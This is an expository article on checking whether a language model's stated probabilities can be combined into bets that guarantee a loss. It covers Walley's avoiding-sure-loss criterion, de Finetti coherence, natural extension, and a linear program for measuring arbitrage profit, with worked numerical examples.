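# Testing a language model's stated probabilities for a guaranteed loss: Walley's avoiding-sure-loss criterion and the problem of noisy answers

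## Background: asking a language model for probabilities and betting against them

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and builds a reply by picking one piece after another. People now ask such models how likely events are, such as a recession, a flood, or a fall in a share price. The model usually replies with a number, and this probability can also be used as a price. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 ought to regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one euro if it rains. Once a model has priced several related events, a bettor can look for a combination of tickets that loses the model money whatever happens. The statistician Peter Walley gave a general criterion, "avoiding sure loss", which prices meet when no such combination exists. Checking it requires only the model's answers and the logical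 relations among the events. But a model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which complicates the check.

### From a prompt to a number

A prompt is the text a user submits to the model. The model handles text as tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks the next one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, while at temperature one it picks at random, giving each token the probability the model assigns to it. The same prompt submitted twice at temperature one can therefore produce two different replies.

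In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this procedure to share prices with fifteen models. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, listed a stock's last 60 daily returns, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The model had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places, in a fixed machine-readable format. They set the temperature to one wherever the provider allowed it. The service they used for the Claude models accepted neither a temperature nor a seed, the starting value that makes random draws repeatable.

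Each of their baseline queries concerns one event and starts a new session, where the model cannot see the other questions or its own earlier answers. This imitates ordinary use, where different people ask different things and share no context. An evaluator can also put several questions into one prompt, or ask them in turn within one conversation, so that the model computes each answer from text that includes the earlier questions and answers. The model can then make its numbers fit together, for example by subtracting its first answer from one, but an early answer can also distort a later one. In all these arrangements, Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear why answers given in one role should agree with answers given in another.

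An evaluator can also get probabilities from a model without using the number stated in its reply. With access to the model's token probabilities, the evaluator can ask whether a claim is true and see how probable "True" and "False" each are as the next token. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two. For example, if "True" has 0.45 and "False" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the result is 0.75. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies the same idea to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. The evaluator can also have the model answer the question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

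All of these methods rely on assumptions. A stated number is informative only if the model can report its own uncertainty. Counting answers works only if their spread reflects uncertainty about the world, but Matta and colleagues point out that the spread comes from the random sampling of tokens instead.

In practice the methods can give very different results. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only 4.9 percent of the variance in the confidence that the model stated for it. Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions about which kind of number is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to how they made the comparison. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the first token of the reply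 may only begin the reasoning, so its probability does not measure the answer the model eventually gives.

The stated number is the natural choice for betting, since users see it and act on it, and any model that can write text can supply it. A *quote* is one number that a model states for one event in one session. Quotes are sampled text. When a model states "95", it has also given probabilities to the other digits it could have produced in place of the 9 and the 5, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over those digits instead of keeping only the ones drawn. If a model gives the tens digit 6 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.3, then at temperature one, about three in ten sessions with the same event and prompt will return a percentage in the fifties, and the rest will return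 one in the sixties.

### Events, stakes and a guaranteed loss

An event either happens or does not. The *outcomes* are the finest mutually exclusive possibilities that a set of events can distinguish, so exactly one of them comes true. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's next-day return into four outcomes: below minus one standard deviation, from there to zero, from zero to plus one, and plus one or more. The event "the return is negative" consists of the first two. Four outcomes give 16 possible events. Andrews and Sarkar leave out the impossible event and the certain one, so they ask 14 questions about each stock.

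A bet on an event has a price *p* and a stake *b*. It costs *b* × *p* and pays *b* if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A bet with a stake of 10 at a price of 0.7 costs 7, so the buyer either gains 3 or loses 7. If 0.7 is a *fair price* for the agent, the agent is willing to take either side of the bet at that price. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, illustrates this with a contract that pays one euro if the event happens. The agent must be ready to buy the contract for 70 cents, and equally ready to sell it for 70 cents and owe the buyer the euro if the event happens. The opponent chooses the agent's side and the stake, and may combine bets at as many of the agent's prices as he likes.

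Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 that a share will rise tomorrow and, in a separate session, 0.5 that it will not. The bettor sells the model a one-unit bet on each event.

| Bet the model buys | Gain if the share rises | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "It rises", for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| "It does not rise", for 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both together | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The model pays 1.1 for the two bets and receives exactly 1, because exactly one of them pays out. Each bet alone is fair by the model's own numbers, since a ticket bought for 0.6 has an expected gain of zero if the chance of winning is 0.6. The guaranteed loss comes from combining the two bets. If the quotes had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would instead have bought both bets from the model for 0.9 and collected 1. He can guarantee a profit unless the two quotes sum to exactly 1.

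A combination of accepted bets that loses at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome is a *sure loss*, and the set of bets an opponent uses to guarantee it is a *Dutch book*. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigned the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance each of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If the model bought a bet on each party at those prices, it would pay 1.2 in total. It would get back 1 if either party won and nothing if a third candidate did, so it would lose at least 0.2. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4 would not create a sure loss, because the remaining 0.2 could be the probability that a third candidate wins. Whether there is a sure loss therefore depends on the full list of outcomes, and an evaluator who gets that list wrong can report a sure loss where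 none exists.

No money changes hands in these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that, for human agents, the loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets, and a person can always decline. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat the profit as a measure of how inconsistent the numbers are, and do not claim that anyone could collect it. It is also disputed whether a number typed in reply to a question counts as a price at all.

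### From Ramsey to Walley

Frank Ramsey noted in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have a Dutch book made against them, meaning a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently and proved that a set of fair prices is safe from a Dutch book exactly when the prices agree with at least one probability distribution over the outcomes. He called such prices *coherent*. De Finetti's agent has to name one price per bet and both buy and sell at it, which is hard for someone who knows little about the event. C. A. B. Smith in 1961 and Peter Williams in 1975 relaxed this requirement by allowing two prices. In Wheeler's illustration, an agent may pay at most 30 cents for the one-euro contract and sell it for no less than 70, with no obligation to trade in between.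 Walley developed this into a full theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the gap between the two prices can reflect thin or conflicting evidence, or the agent's inability to pin down its own opinion more precisely. A single probability stated by a language model, read as a fair price, is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

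### Why evaluators want the test

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait for the outcomes. On long-range questions, a model can be obsolete before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues, who tested their models in 2024, released a benchmark of 3,000 checks on forecasts about events that resolve in 2028. Testing on past events avoids the delay, but the model may have read the results during training. For this reason, Andrews and Sarkar, who also measured accuracy, used stock data from after their main model's release date.

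The search for a sure loss avoids both problems. A model that had memorised every result would state ones and zeros that fit together perfectly, so its memory could not produce a false alarm. It could, however, hide an incoherence that would show up on fresh questions. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, on the condition that the company was still listed then. If the company is delisted, nobody can ever score the forecast, but the bettor can still check the quotes today.

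The test also needs no human graders, because an evaluator can generate thousands of events whose logical relations are known by construction. Andrews stresses that the test is exhaustive as well, because de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions. If the bettor has searched all combinations of bets and found no sure loss, some probability distribution fits every answer, and no other check of the probability axioms on those answers can find a violation. Checking only that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one can miss faults elsewhere.

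Coherence is very weak evidence of *accuracy*, which is closeness to what actually happens. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. It assigns 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to all others. These numbers form a probability distribution, so the forecaster is coherent and no bettor can guarantee a profit from it in advance, but anyone who bets against it will almost certainly make a lot of money.

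*Calibration* is a different property again. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Most research on the confidence of language models measures calibration, but Matta and colleagues show how weak a standard this can be. A model that answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly, and would attach a confidence of 0.6 to any answer, is perfectly calibrated over the answers it gives. But on a question with four options it would attach 0.6 to each, so a bettor could sell it bets on all four for a total of 2.4, when only one can pay out, returning 1. A calibrated forecaster can therefore be open to a large sure loss, and a coherent one can still be very inaccurate.

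### When the price keeps changing

De Finetti's agent names one price for each event and keeps to it. A language model may give a different number each time someone asks, which affects what a sure loss means. Paleka and colleagues mention an election model that gives a candidate a 48 percent chance with one random seed and 50 percent with another, and they see no reason to reject the model for that difference. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a score that grows gradually with the size of the violation.

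Random variation in a model's quotes can produce a sure loss even when its average quotes are coherent. Suppose the model quotes 0.48 or 0.50 for the candidate's victory, with equal probability, and in a separate session independently quotes 0.52 or 0.50 for the candidate's defeat, also with equal probability. The average quotes are 0.49 and 0.51, which sum to 1. But a quarter of the pairs sum to 1.02 and another quarter to 0.98, so a bettor who takes one quote for each event finds a sure loss half the time. The bettor has computed each loss correctly from the quotes the model gave.

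A model's stated probabilities can vary between repeated samples. They may also shift when the evaluator rephrases a question or asks the questions in a different order, and the shifts from rewording and reordering are not guaranteed to cancel out. A loss found by the computation may therefore show that the model is incoherent, or only that its answers are noisy.

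## Desirable gambles and the avoiding-sure-loss criterion

To test a list of quotes for a sure loss, an evaluator first turns each quote into one or more bets with a definite gain or loss in every outcome. Walley calls such a bet a gamble. His criterion applies to any collection of gambles that an agent accepts, whether they come from single probabilities, price ranges or comparisons of two events.

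### Gambles and the rules for combining them

A *gamble* is a function that assigns a gain or loss to each outcome. Andrews and Sarkar divide a share's return into four ranges, so a gamble on the return is a list of four numbers. The ticket that pays 1 if the return is negative is (1, 1, 0, 0), because the first two ranges lie below zero. Buying this ticket for 0.7 is the gamble (0.3, 0.3, −0.7, −0.7), and selling it for 0.7 reverses the signs. De Finetti used one letter for both an event and the ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and Walley (1999) keeps this convention in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*. If A is the event that the return is negative, the purchase is A − 0.7, the sale is 0.7 − A, and the ticket on "not A" is 1 − A.

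The gains are measured in units of utility, so each further unit is worth as much to the agent as the last. Money has this property only when the stakes are small compared with what the agent owns, which is why Miranda gives the contestant in a game-show example 50,000 euros before the betting starts. A language model owns nothing, so in its case the linear scale is an assumption of the test.

A gamble is *desirable* if the agent accepts it. The theory starts from the gambles an agent has accepted and adds rules for what else it should accept or refuse. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives four:

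1. *Avoiding sure loss*: the agent refuses every gamble that loses in all outcomes.
2. *Accepting non-negative gain*: the agent accepts every gamble that loses in no outcome.
3. *Positive scaling*: an agent that accepts a gamble also accepts any positive multiple of it.
4. *Combination*: an agent that accepts two gambles also accepts their sum.

With only two outcomes, we can draw the rules on a graph. Each gamble is a point, with the gain if A happens on the horizontal axis and the gain if A does not happen on the vertical axis. Scaling and combination turn a few accepted gambles into a wedge with its tip at the origin. The second rule puts the whole upper right quadrant into the wedge, and the first keeps the wedge out of the lower left quadrant, where both outcomes bring a loss.

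The criterion depends most on the combination rule, which is also the easiest to dispute. A person might pay 0.6 for one ticket or 0.5 for another and still not want to hold both. The linear scale addresses this objection because, if holding the first ticket does not change what a further unit of gain is worth, it gives the agent no reason to value the second ticket differently.

### From quotes to gambles

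The *buying price* of a gamble X, called the lower prevision in the technical literature, is the highest price the agent will pay for it. The *selling price*, or upper prevision, is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. Miranda defines both more carefully, as limits, so the agent will pay any amount below its buying price but may or may not pay exactly that price.

The theory can be stated using only buying prices or only selling prices, because every sale is equivalent to a purchase. For example, selling a ticket on A for 0.9 gives the gamble 0.9 − A, and buying a ticket on "not A" for 0.1 gives the same gamble, since (1 − A) − 0.1 = 0.9 − A.

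| What the agent states | Gambles it accepts |
|---|---|
| Fair price *p* for A | A − *p* and *p* − A |
| Buying price *p* for A | A − *p* |
| Selling price *q* for A | *q* − A |
| A is at least as likely as B | A − B |
| Fair price *p* for A, on condition that B happens | B(A − *p*) and B(*p* − A) |

If the evaluator reads a language model's single stated probability as a fair price, it belongs in the first row. Reading it as a buying price is much more lenient. For example, a model might state 0.4 for a share rising and 0.5 for it not rising. If these are fair prices, the model faces a sure loss because the bettor can make it sell both tickets. As buying prices, they commit the model only to buying both tickets, which gains it 0.1 for certain.

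With the fourth row, the evaluator can combine comparisons with numbers. Walley gives the example of someone who judges that the home team in a football match is at least as likely to win as to draw. Upper and lower bounds on the two probabilities cannot express this judgement adequately, but the gamble "win minus draw" (W − D) can. If a language model makes the same comparison, and in other sessions quotes fair prices of 0.3 for a win and 0.4 for a draw, it accepts W − D from the comparison, 0.3 − W as a seller and D − 0.4 as a buyer. These three gambles add up to −0.1 in every outcome.

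The last row describes a bet that is called off, with all money returned, if B does not happen. According to Miranda, Williams used such bets to define the price of a gamble X given B, as the limit of the prices μ at which the agent accepts B(X − μ). Andrews and Sarkar's questions have this form, since they ask about a share's return years ahead on condition that the company is still listed.

The table does not specify which quotes belong in the same set. If a model quotes 0.50 for an event A in one session and 0.48 in another, and the evaluator puts both quotes into one set, the gambles A − 0.50 and 0.48 − A together lose 0.02 whether or not A occurs. A gamble does not record the session or wording that produced its price, so the two answers count as simultaneous commitments by one agent.

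The word "accept" is also ambiguous, since an agent may be willing to take a gamble or may strictly prefer it to doing nothing. A fair price *p* for A yields the gambles A − *p* and *p* − A, which sum to zero in every outcome. An agent can be willing to take either, but it cannot strictly prefer both to doing nothing. If it did, then by the combination rule it would strictly prefer the zero gamble to doing nothing, although the two are the same. Theories of strict desirability therefore exclude the zero gamble, under an axiom that *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) calls avoiding null gain. Walley's 1991 book instead uses *almost-desirable* gambles, which the agent would accept if any positive amount, however small, were added to them. A fair price then commits the agent to accepting A − *p* + ε and *p* − A + ε for every positive ε.

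This makes no difference to detecting a sure loss. If the agent loses 0.1 on two gambles together in every outcome, the bettor can add 0.01 to each and the agent still loses 0.08. Quaeghebeur shows that, in general, such additions never change whether a set of prices avoids sure loss. Walley does need strict preference to tell a real preference from a weak one, and to update on events that had a probability of zero.

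### Walley's condition

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be gambles with buying prices P(X₁), …, P(Xₙ), and let a bettor choose a stake λᵢ of zero or more for each. The prices *avoid sure loss* if, for every finite selection of gambles and every choice of such stakes,

sup over outcomes of Σ λᵢ (Xᵢ − P(Xᵢ)) ≥ 0.

The sum is the agent's total gain, and the supremum, "sup", is that gain in the agent's best outcome (the maximum, if there are finitely many outcomes). The condition requires the agent to at least break even in that outcome. If the supremum is −δ, with δ > 0, the agent loses at least δ in every outcome. The stakes cannot be negative, because the agent has offered only to buy. Any selling price enters the formula as a buying price for the reversed gamble.

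Suppose an agent will sell a ticket on A for 0.3 and a ticket on "not A" for 0.6, and a bettor buys one of each.

| Bet the agent sells | Gain if A happens | Gain if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| A, for 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Not A, for 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both together | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent collects 0.9 and must pay out 1. With both stakes set to 1, the supremum in the formula is −0.1, so the prices incur a sure loss.

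A sure loss can vary in size between outcomes, and it can arise from gambles other than tickets on events. In Miranda's game show, a contestant draws a green, red or black ball from an urn. One prize is worth 10,000, 5,000 or 0 euros for green, red and black respectively, and another is worth 0, 5,000 or 9,000. The contestant pays 5,000 euros for the first and 5,500 for the second, or 10,500 in total. Together the prizes are worth 10,000 euros if the ball is green or red and 9,000 if it is black, so the contestant loses 500 or 1,500 euros, and the supremum of the net gain is −500.

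Most losing bets do not violate the condition. A ticket bought for 0.7 may well lose, but it may also win. The condition even permits some bets that can never win. If a model assigns 1 to an event that is not certain, a ticket bought at that price gains nothing if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. This bet passes because its best outcome is zero. The axioms in Walley's paper are stricter here and rule out any gamble that can lose but cannot gain.

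Conditional quotes can also pass because the model's best outcome is a gain of zero. Suppose a model is asked about a share's return in ten years' time, on condition that the company is still listed, and it quotes 0.6 for a positive return and 0.5 for anything else. If a bettor sells it both bets at those prices, the model loses 0.1 if the company is still listed. If the company has been delisted, both bets are void and the model loses nothing, so the supremum of its gain over all outcomes is zero. These quotes fail Williams's condition, which, as Miranda presents it, takes the supremum only over outcomes in which at least one of the bets is in force.

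The bettor can also use one more quote to make the model lose whether or not the company is still listed. If the model will pay 0.9 for a ticket on the company still being listed, the bettor sells it a tenth of such a ticket for 0.09. If the company is listed, this extra bet gains the model 0.01 and reduces its total loss to 0.09. If the company is delisted, the model loses the 0.09 it paid, so it loses 0.09 either way, which is a sure loss in Walley's sense.

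### Why one probability distribution is enough

The condition covers infinitely many choices of stakes, so nobody could check them one at a time. But there is an equivalent condition that doesn't involve stakes. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018) state in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* that, for finitely many gambles and outcomes, the gambles avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives each of them an expected gain of at least zero.

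The expected gain from buying a ticket on event A at price *p* is the probability of A minus *p*, so it is non-negative when the probability is at least *p*. A distribution is therefore consistent with all the prices if it gives each event a probability no lower than its buying price and no higher than its selling price. These distributions form the *credal set*, and the prices avoid sure loss exactly when this set is not empty. With selling prices of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for "not A", the probability of A would have to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.4, so the credal set is empty and the prices do not avoid sure loss.

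For one half of the proof, suppose a distribution gives every accepted gamble an expected gain of at least zero. Because expected gains add up, every combination of these gambles with non-negative stakes also has an expected gain of at least zero. A combination that loses at least δ in every outcome would have an expected gain of at most −δ under any distribution, so the existence of this one distribution rules out every Dutch book.

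The other half must show that a distribution exists when there is no sure loss. Treat each gamble as a point with one coordinate per outcome, as in the drawing with two outcomes. The combinations the agent accepts form a cone, and the gambles that lose in every outcome form another region. Both are convex, meaning the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the two regions do not meet, a flat surface through the origin separates them.

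This surface corresponds to a list of weights, one for each outcome. The weighted sum of gains is at least zero for every accepted combination and at most zero for every gamble that always loses. No weight can be negative, because a gamble that lost a huge amount in that outcome and very little in the others would then have a positive weighted sum, even though it always loses. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to one, which gives the probabilities needed for the theorem. Nakharutai and colleagues express the same pairing of stakes and probabilities as two linear programs, which a computer can solve.

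With fair prices, the result becomes de Finetti's theorem. An agent with a fair price *p* for A accepts both A − *p* and *p* − A. The first requires the probability of A to be at least *p*, and the second requires it to be at most *p*, so it must equal *p*. Fair prices therefore avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution reproduces every one of them, which is what de Finetti meant by coherent. His own formula uses the single gamble A − *p* for both buying and selling by allowing negative stakes, since a stake of −λ on A − *p* is a stake of λ on *p* − A.

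Quotes on several events can be inconsistent as a set even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose a model quotes 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for both happening. Any two of these numbers fit some probability distribution, but all three together do not. The bettor sells the model tickets on A and B for a total of 1.3 and buys from it the ticket on both for 0.2, so the model has paid a net 1.1. The model gets back 1 if at least one of the events happens (if both do, it collects 2 and pays out 1) and nothing otherwise, so it loses at least 0.1 in every case.

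An example from Miranda shows why the bettor must be free to mix purchases and sales. It has five outcomes and four gambles, all priced at zero. The prices satisfy Walley's coherence criterion, which is stricter than avoiding sure loss, whether they are all buying prices or all selling prices. But if they are fair prices, an agent that buys two of the gambles and sells the other two loses exactly 1 in every outcome. An evaluator who tested only purchases, and then only sales, would find no sure loss.

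The theorem also applies when a language model states ranges instead of single numbers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) calls a wide interval honest ignorance if some probability distribution fits all the stated intervals, and calls intervals of any width incoherent if none does. For example, a model might put A between 0 and 0.4 and "not A" between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are wide, but their upper ends are the prices at which the model would sell a ticket paying 1 on each outcome. A bettor can buy both tickets for 0.9 and is certain to collect 1, for a profit of 0.1.

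### Walley's stricter coherence and natural extension

"Coherent" and "avoids sure loss" mean the same thing for fair prices, but not for separate buying and selling prices. For those, Walley's "coherent" also requires that no buying price be lower, and no selling price higher, than the agent's other prices imply.

Suppose an agent gives the range [0.2, 0.9] for A, meaning it will buy A at 0.2 and sell it at 0.9. It will also buy "not A" at 0.5. It therefore accepts the gambles A − 0.2, 0.9 − A and 0.5 − A. If A has probability 0.4, their expected gains are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. None is negative, so the prices avoid sure loss. But buying "not A" at 0.5 is the same as selling A at 0.5, so the agent is committed to selling A for less than 0.9, the lowest selling price it stated.

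To catch this, Walley's coherence condition subtracts a multiple of one further gamble X₀ at its stated price:

sup over outcomes of [Σ λᵢ (Xᵢ − P(Xᵢ)) − λ₀ (X₀ − P(X₀))] ≥ 0.

In the example, subtracting 0.9 − A from 0.5 − A leaves −0.4 in both outcomes, so the condition fails. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* explains that avoiding sure loss involves only bets in favour of the priced quantities, while coherence also allows at most one bet against them. A bettor cannot collect this 0.4, because the agent never agreed to *buy* A at 0.9. The agent loses trade instead, because it refuses to sell a ticket on A for 0.7 but will take on the same obligation for 0.5 if the customer describes it as a bet on "not A".

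The credal set shows the same fault. The distributions consistent with all three prices give A a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The buying price of 0.2 is the lowest value in this range, as it should be, but the selling price of 0.9 is well above the highest. Prices are coherent in Walley's sense when each one is a bound that some distribution in the credal set attains.

*Natural extension* works out the prices that follow from what the agent has already accepted, and one of its uses is to replace slack prices with the exact bounds. The natural extension of a buying price to a gamble X is the highest price μ (strictly, the supremum) for which X − μ pays at least as much in every outcome as some combination of accepted gambles. Here it leaves the buying price for A at 0.2, lowers the selling price to 0.5, and gives "not A" the range [0.5, 0.8].

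Natural extension also gives bounds for events the model wasn't asked about. If a model gives fair prices of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the implied range for both happening is [0.3, 0.6]. A third quote, for both happening, is consistent with some probability distribution if it falls within that range, and otherwise creates a sure loss, as the 0.2 above does.

Avoiding sure loss is a weaker requirement than coherence. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that it does not require the price to rise with the payoff. An agent could offer 0.1 for a ticket on a share falling by more than one standard deviation and only 0.05 for a ticket on its falling at all, although the second ticket pays whenever the first does. These offers avoid sure loss if they are only buying prices, but not if they are fair prices, at which the agent would also sell. A bettor could then sell the agent the first ticket,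 buy the second from it and keep at least 0.05. The same work notes that avoiding sure loss is simpler to check than coherence. Walley adds that people's intuitive reasoning is unlikely to satisfy coherence, so weaker properties such as avoiding sure loss may be more useful for describing it. If an evaluator reads each of a model's quotes as a fair price, the two requirements coincide and the evaluator does not have to choose between them.

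Natural extension is useless once there is a sure loss. If an agent accepts a combination that loses 0.1 in every outcome, then by the scaling rule it also accepts one that loses 1,000 in every outcome. Buying a one-unit ticket for 1,000 is never worse than that, so the rules commit the agent to buying it. The same argument works for any gamble at any price, which is why Miranda gives the natural extension as infinite. In the drawing with two outcomes, the wedge of accepted gambles now covers the whole plane. This happens whether the original loss was 0.1 or 0.0001, so the yes-or-no criterion does not distinguish a large inconsistency from a rounding error.

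## Computing the largest guaranteed loss

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks only whether a language model's probabilities allow a Dutch book, because a bettor can scale up any guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake to 1 and compute the largest profit a bettor can guarantee within that limit. They call it the *arbitrage profit*, and it is zero exactly when the quotes are coherent.

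### From a list of quotes to a linear program

In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave Andrews and Sarkar a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall between minus one standard deviation and zero, and 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and plus one. It gave 0.8167 for the whole range from minus one to plus one. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833.

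The evaluator first works out the possible outcomes. Three events allow eight combinations of true and false, but only three are possible here: the return is in the lower range, in the upper range, or outside both. Each possible outcome becomes a column of a matrix M, and each event becomes a row. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it does not.

| Event | Quote | Lower range | Upper range | Outside both |
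|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper range | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either range | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let pᵢ be the quote for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, positive if he buys the ticket from the model and negative if he sells it. In outcome j this bet earns him bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). He then solves the following problem:

maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

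Since t cannot exceed his profit in any outcome, the largest possible t is the most he can guarantee. The absolute values are not linear, but he can remove them by splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold, both zero or more. The problem is then a linear program, in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. Andrews and Sarkar's full set of 14 events and four outcomes needs only 28 such amounts, the variable t, one constraint per outcome and the limit on the total stake.

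In the example, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. He pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so he keeps about 0.0111.

### Why the profit equals a distance

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number ε such that changing every quote by at most ε can make the list coherent. This number is called the sup-norm distance from the quotes to the coherent set. In the example, raising the two low quotes by 0.0111 each and lowering the high one by the same amount closes the gap of 0.0334. Smaller changes would not close it, because at least one of the three quotes must change by at least a third of the gap.

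One half of the proof shows that the bettor's guaranteed profit can never exceed this distance. Let π be a probability distribution over the outcomes that gives each event i a probability (Mπ)ᵢ within ε of its quote pᵢ. The bettor's expected profit under π is Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most ε times his total stake, and so at most ε. His guaranteed profit cannot exceed his expected profit, so it is also at most ε.

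The other half shows that he can earn the full distance. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so his profit in the worst outcome equals his expected profit under the worst distribution. The arbitrage profit is therefore what he gets if he chooses his stakes first and an opponent then chooses π to minimize his expected profit. The expected profit is linear in the stakes and linear in π, and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded, so by the minimax theorem he gets the same profit if the opponent chooses first.

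So suppose the opponent chooses π first. The bettor then puts his entire stake on the event whose quote is furthest from its probability under π, buying if the quote is too low and selling if it is too high, and earns exactly that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the π that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and that minimum is the distance.

This equivalence lets anyone check a reported profit without rerunning the program. A list of stakes proves that the profit is at least the reported size, and a distribution proves that it is no larger. The equivalence also limits the effect of rounding. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each quote by at most 0.00005 and cannot create an arbitrage profit above 0.00005 from a coherent list.

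### Conditional quotes

The program can also include a quote for X conditional on Z. The bet is called off if Z does not happen, so its profit is zero in every outcome without Z.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that interest rates will fall (Z). It gives a probability of 0.8 that a share price will rise (X) if rates fall, and 0.4 if they do not. These probabilities imply 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for X, but when asked about X directly, the model gives 0.7. The bettor then has the model take the following bets.

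| Bet the model takes | X and Z | Z only | X only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys X for 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Sells X given Z for 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells X given not Z for 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Sells 0.4 units of Z at 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Together | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without the bet on Z, the model would gain 0.1 if rates fell and lose 0.3 if they did not. Selling 0.4 units of Z makes the two results equal. The stakes add up to 3.4, so the arbitrage profit is 0.1/3.4, or about 0.029.

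The distance needs a more careful definition when some quotes are conditional. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, follow a proposal by Potyka and apply the permitted error to the probability of "X and Z" minus 0.8 times the probability of Z. An error in a conditional quote then counts in proportion to how likely its condition is. In the example, the nearest coherent list changes the quotes for X and for Z by 0.029 each, but it changes the two conditional quotes by 0.056 and 0.063. Limiting the errors in the conditional quotes directly would make the program nonlinear, because it would multiply one unknown by another, and a solver could stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

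A distribution that gives Z a probability of zero satisfies every quote conditional on Z, even two that contradict each other. De Finetti's stricter treatment of conditional probability rules this out, but De Bona and Finger note that the evaluator then has to solve a sequence of linear programs. Andrews and Sarkar's questions about returns years ahead all share the condition that the company is still listed, so an evaluator can leave delisting out of the outcomes and use the ordinary linear program.

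### How the limit on stakes changes the result

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and call the result a rate of incoherence. They consider three ways to measure the size of one bet: its stake, the most the agent can lose on it, and the most the bettor can lose on it. For several bets, they either add up the sizes or take the largest. Suppose an agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket on A and 0.6 for a ticket on "not A". If the bettor sells the agent one of each, the agent is certain to lose 0.2, and the three measures and two ways of combining them give six different rates for this loss.

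| Size of one bet | Loss divided by the sum of sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agent's largest possible loss | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Bettor's largest possible loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The arbitrage profit corresponds to the 0.10. Schervish and colleagues found no practical interpretation for dividing by the stake, whereas the possible losses can be read as the sums each side would have to set aside to cover its bets. But dividing by the stake gives more sensible results when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If an agent pays 0.001 for a ticket on an impossible event, it loses 0.001, the most it can lose on that ticket. Dividing by possible losses therefore gives a rate of 1, which would fall to 0 if the price were 0. Dividing by the stake gives 0.001. This makes the stake better for noisy quotes, because a small change in a quote can change the score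 only slightly.

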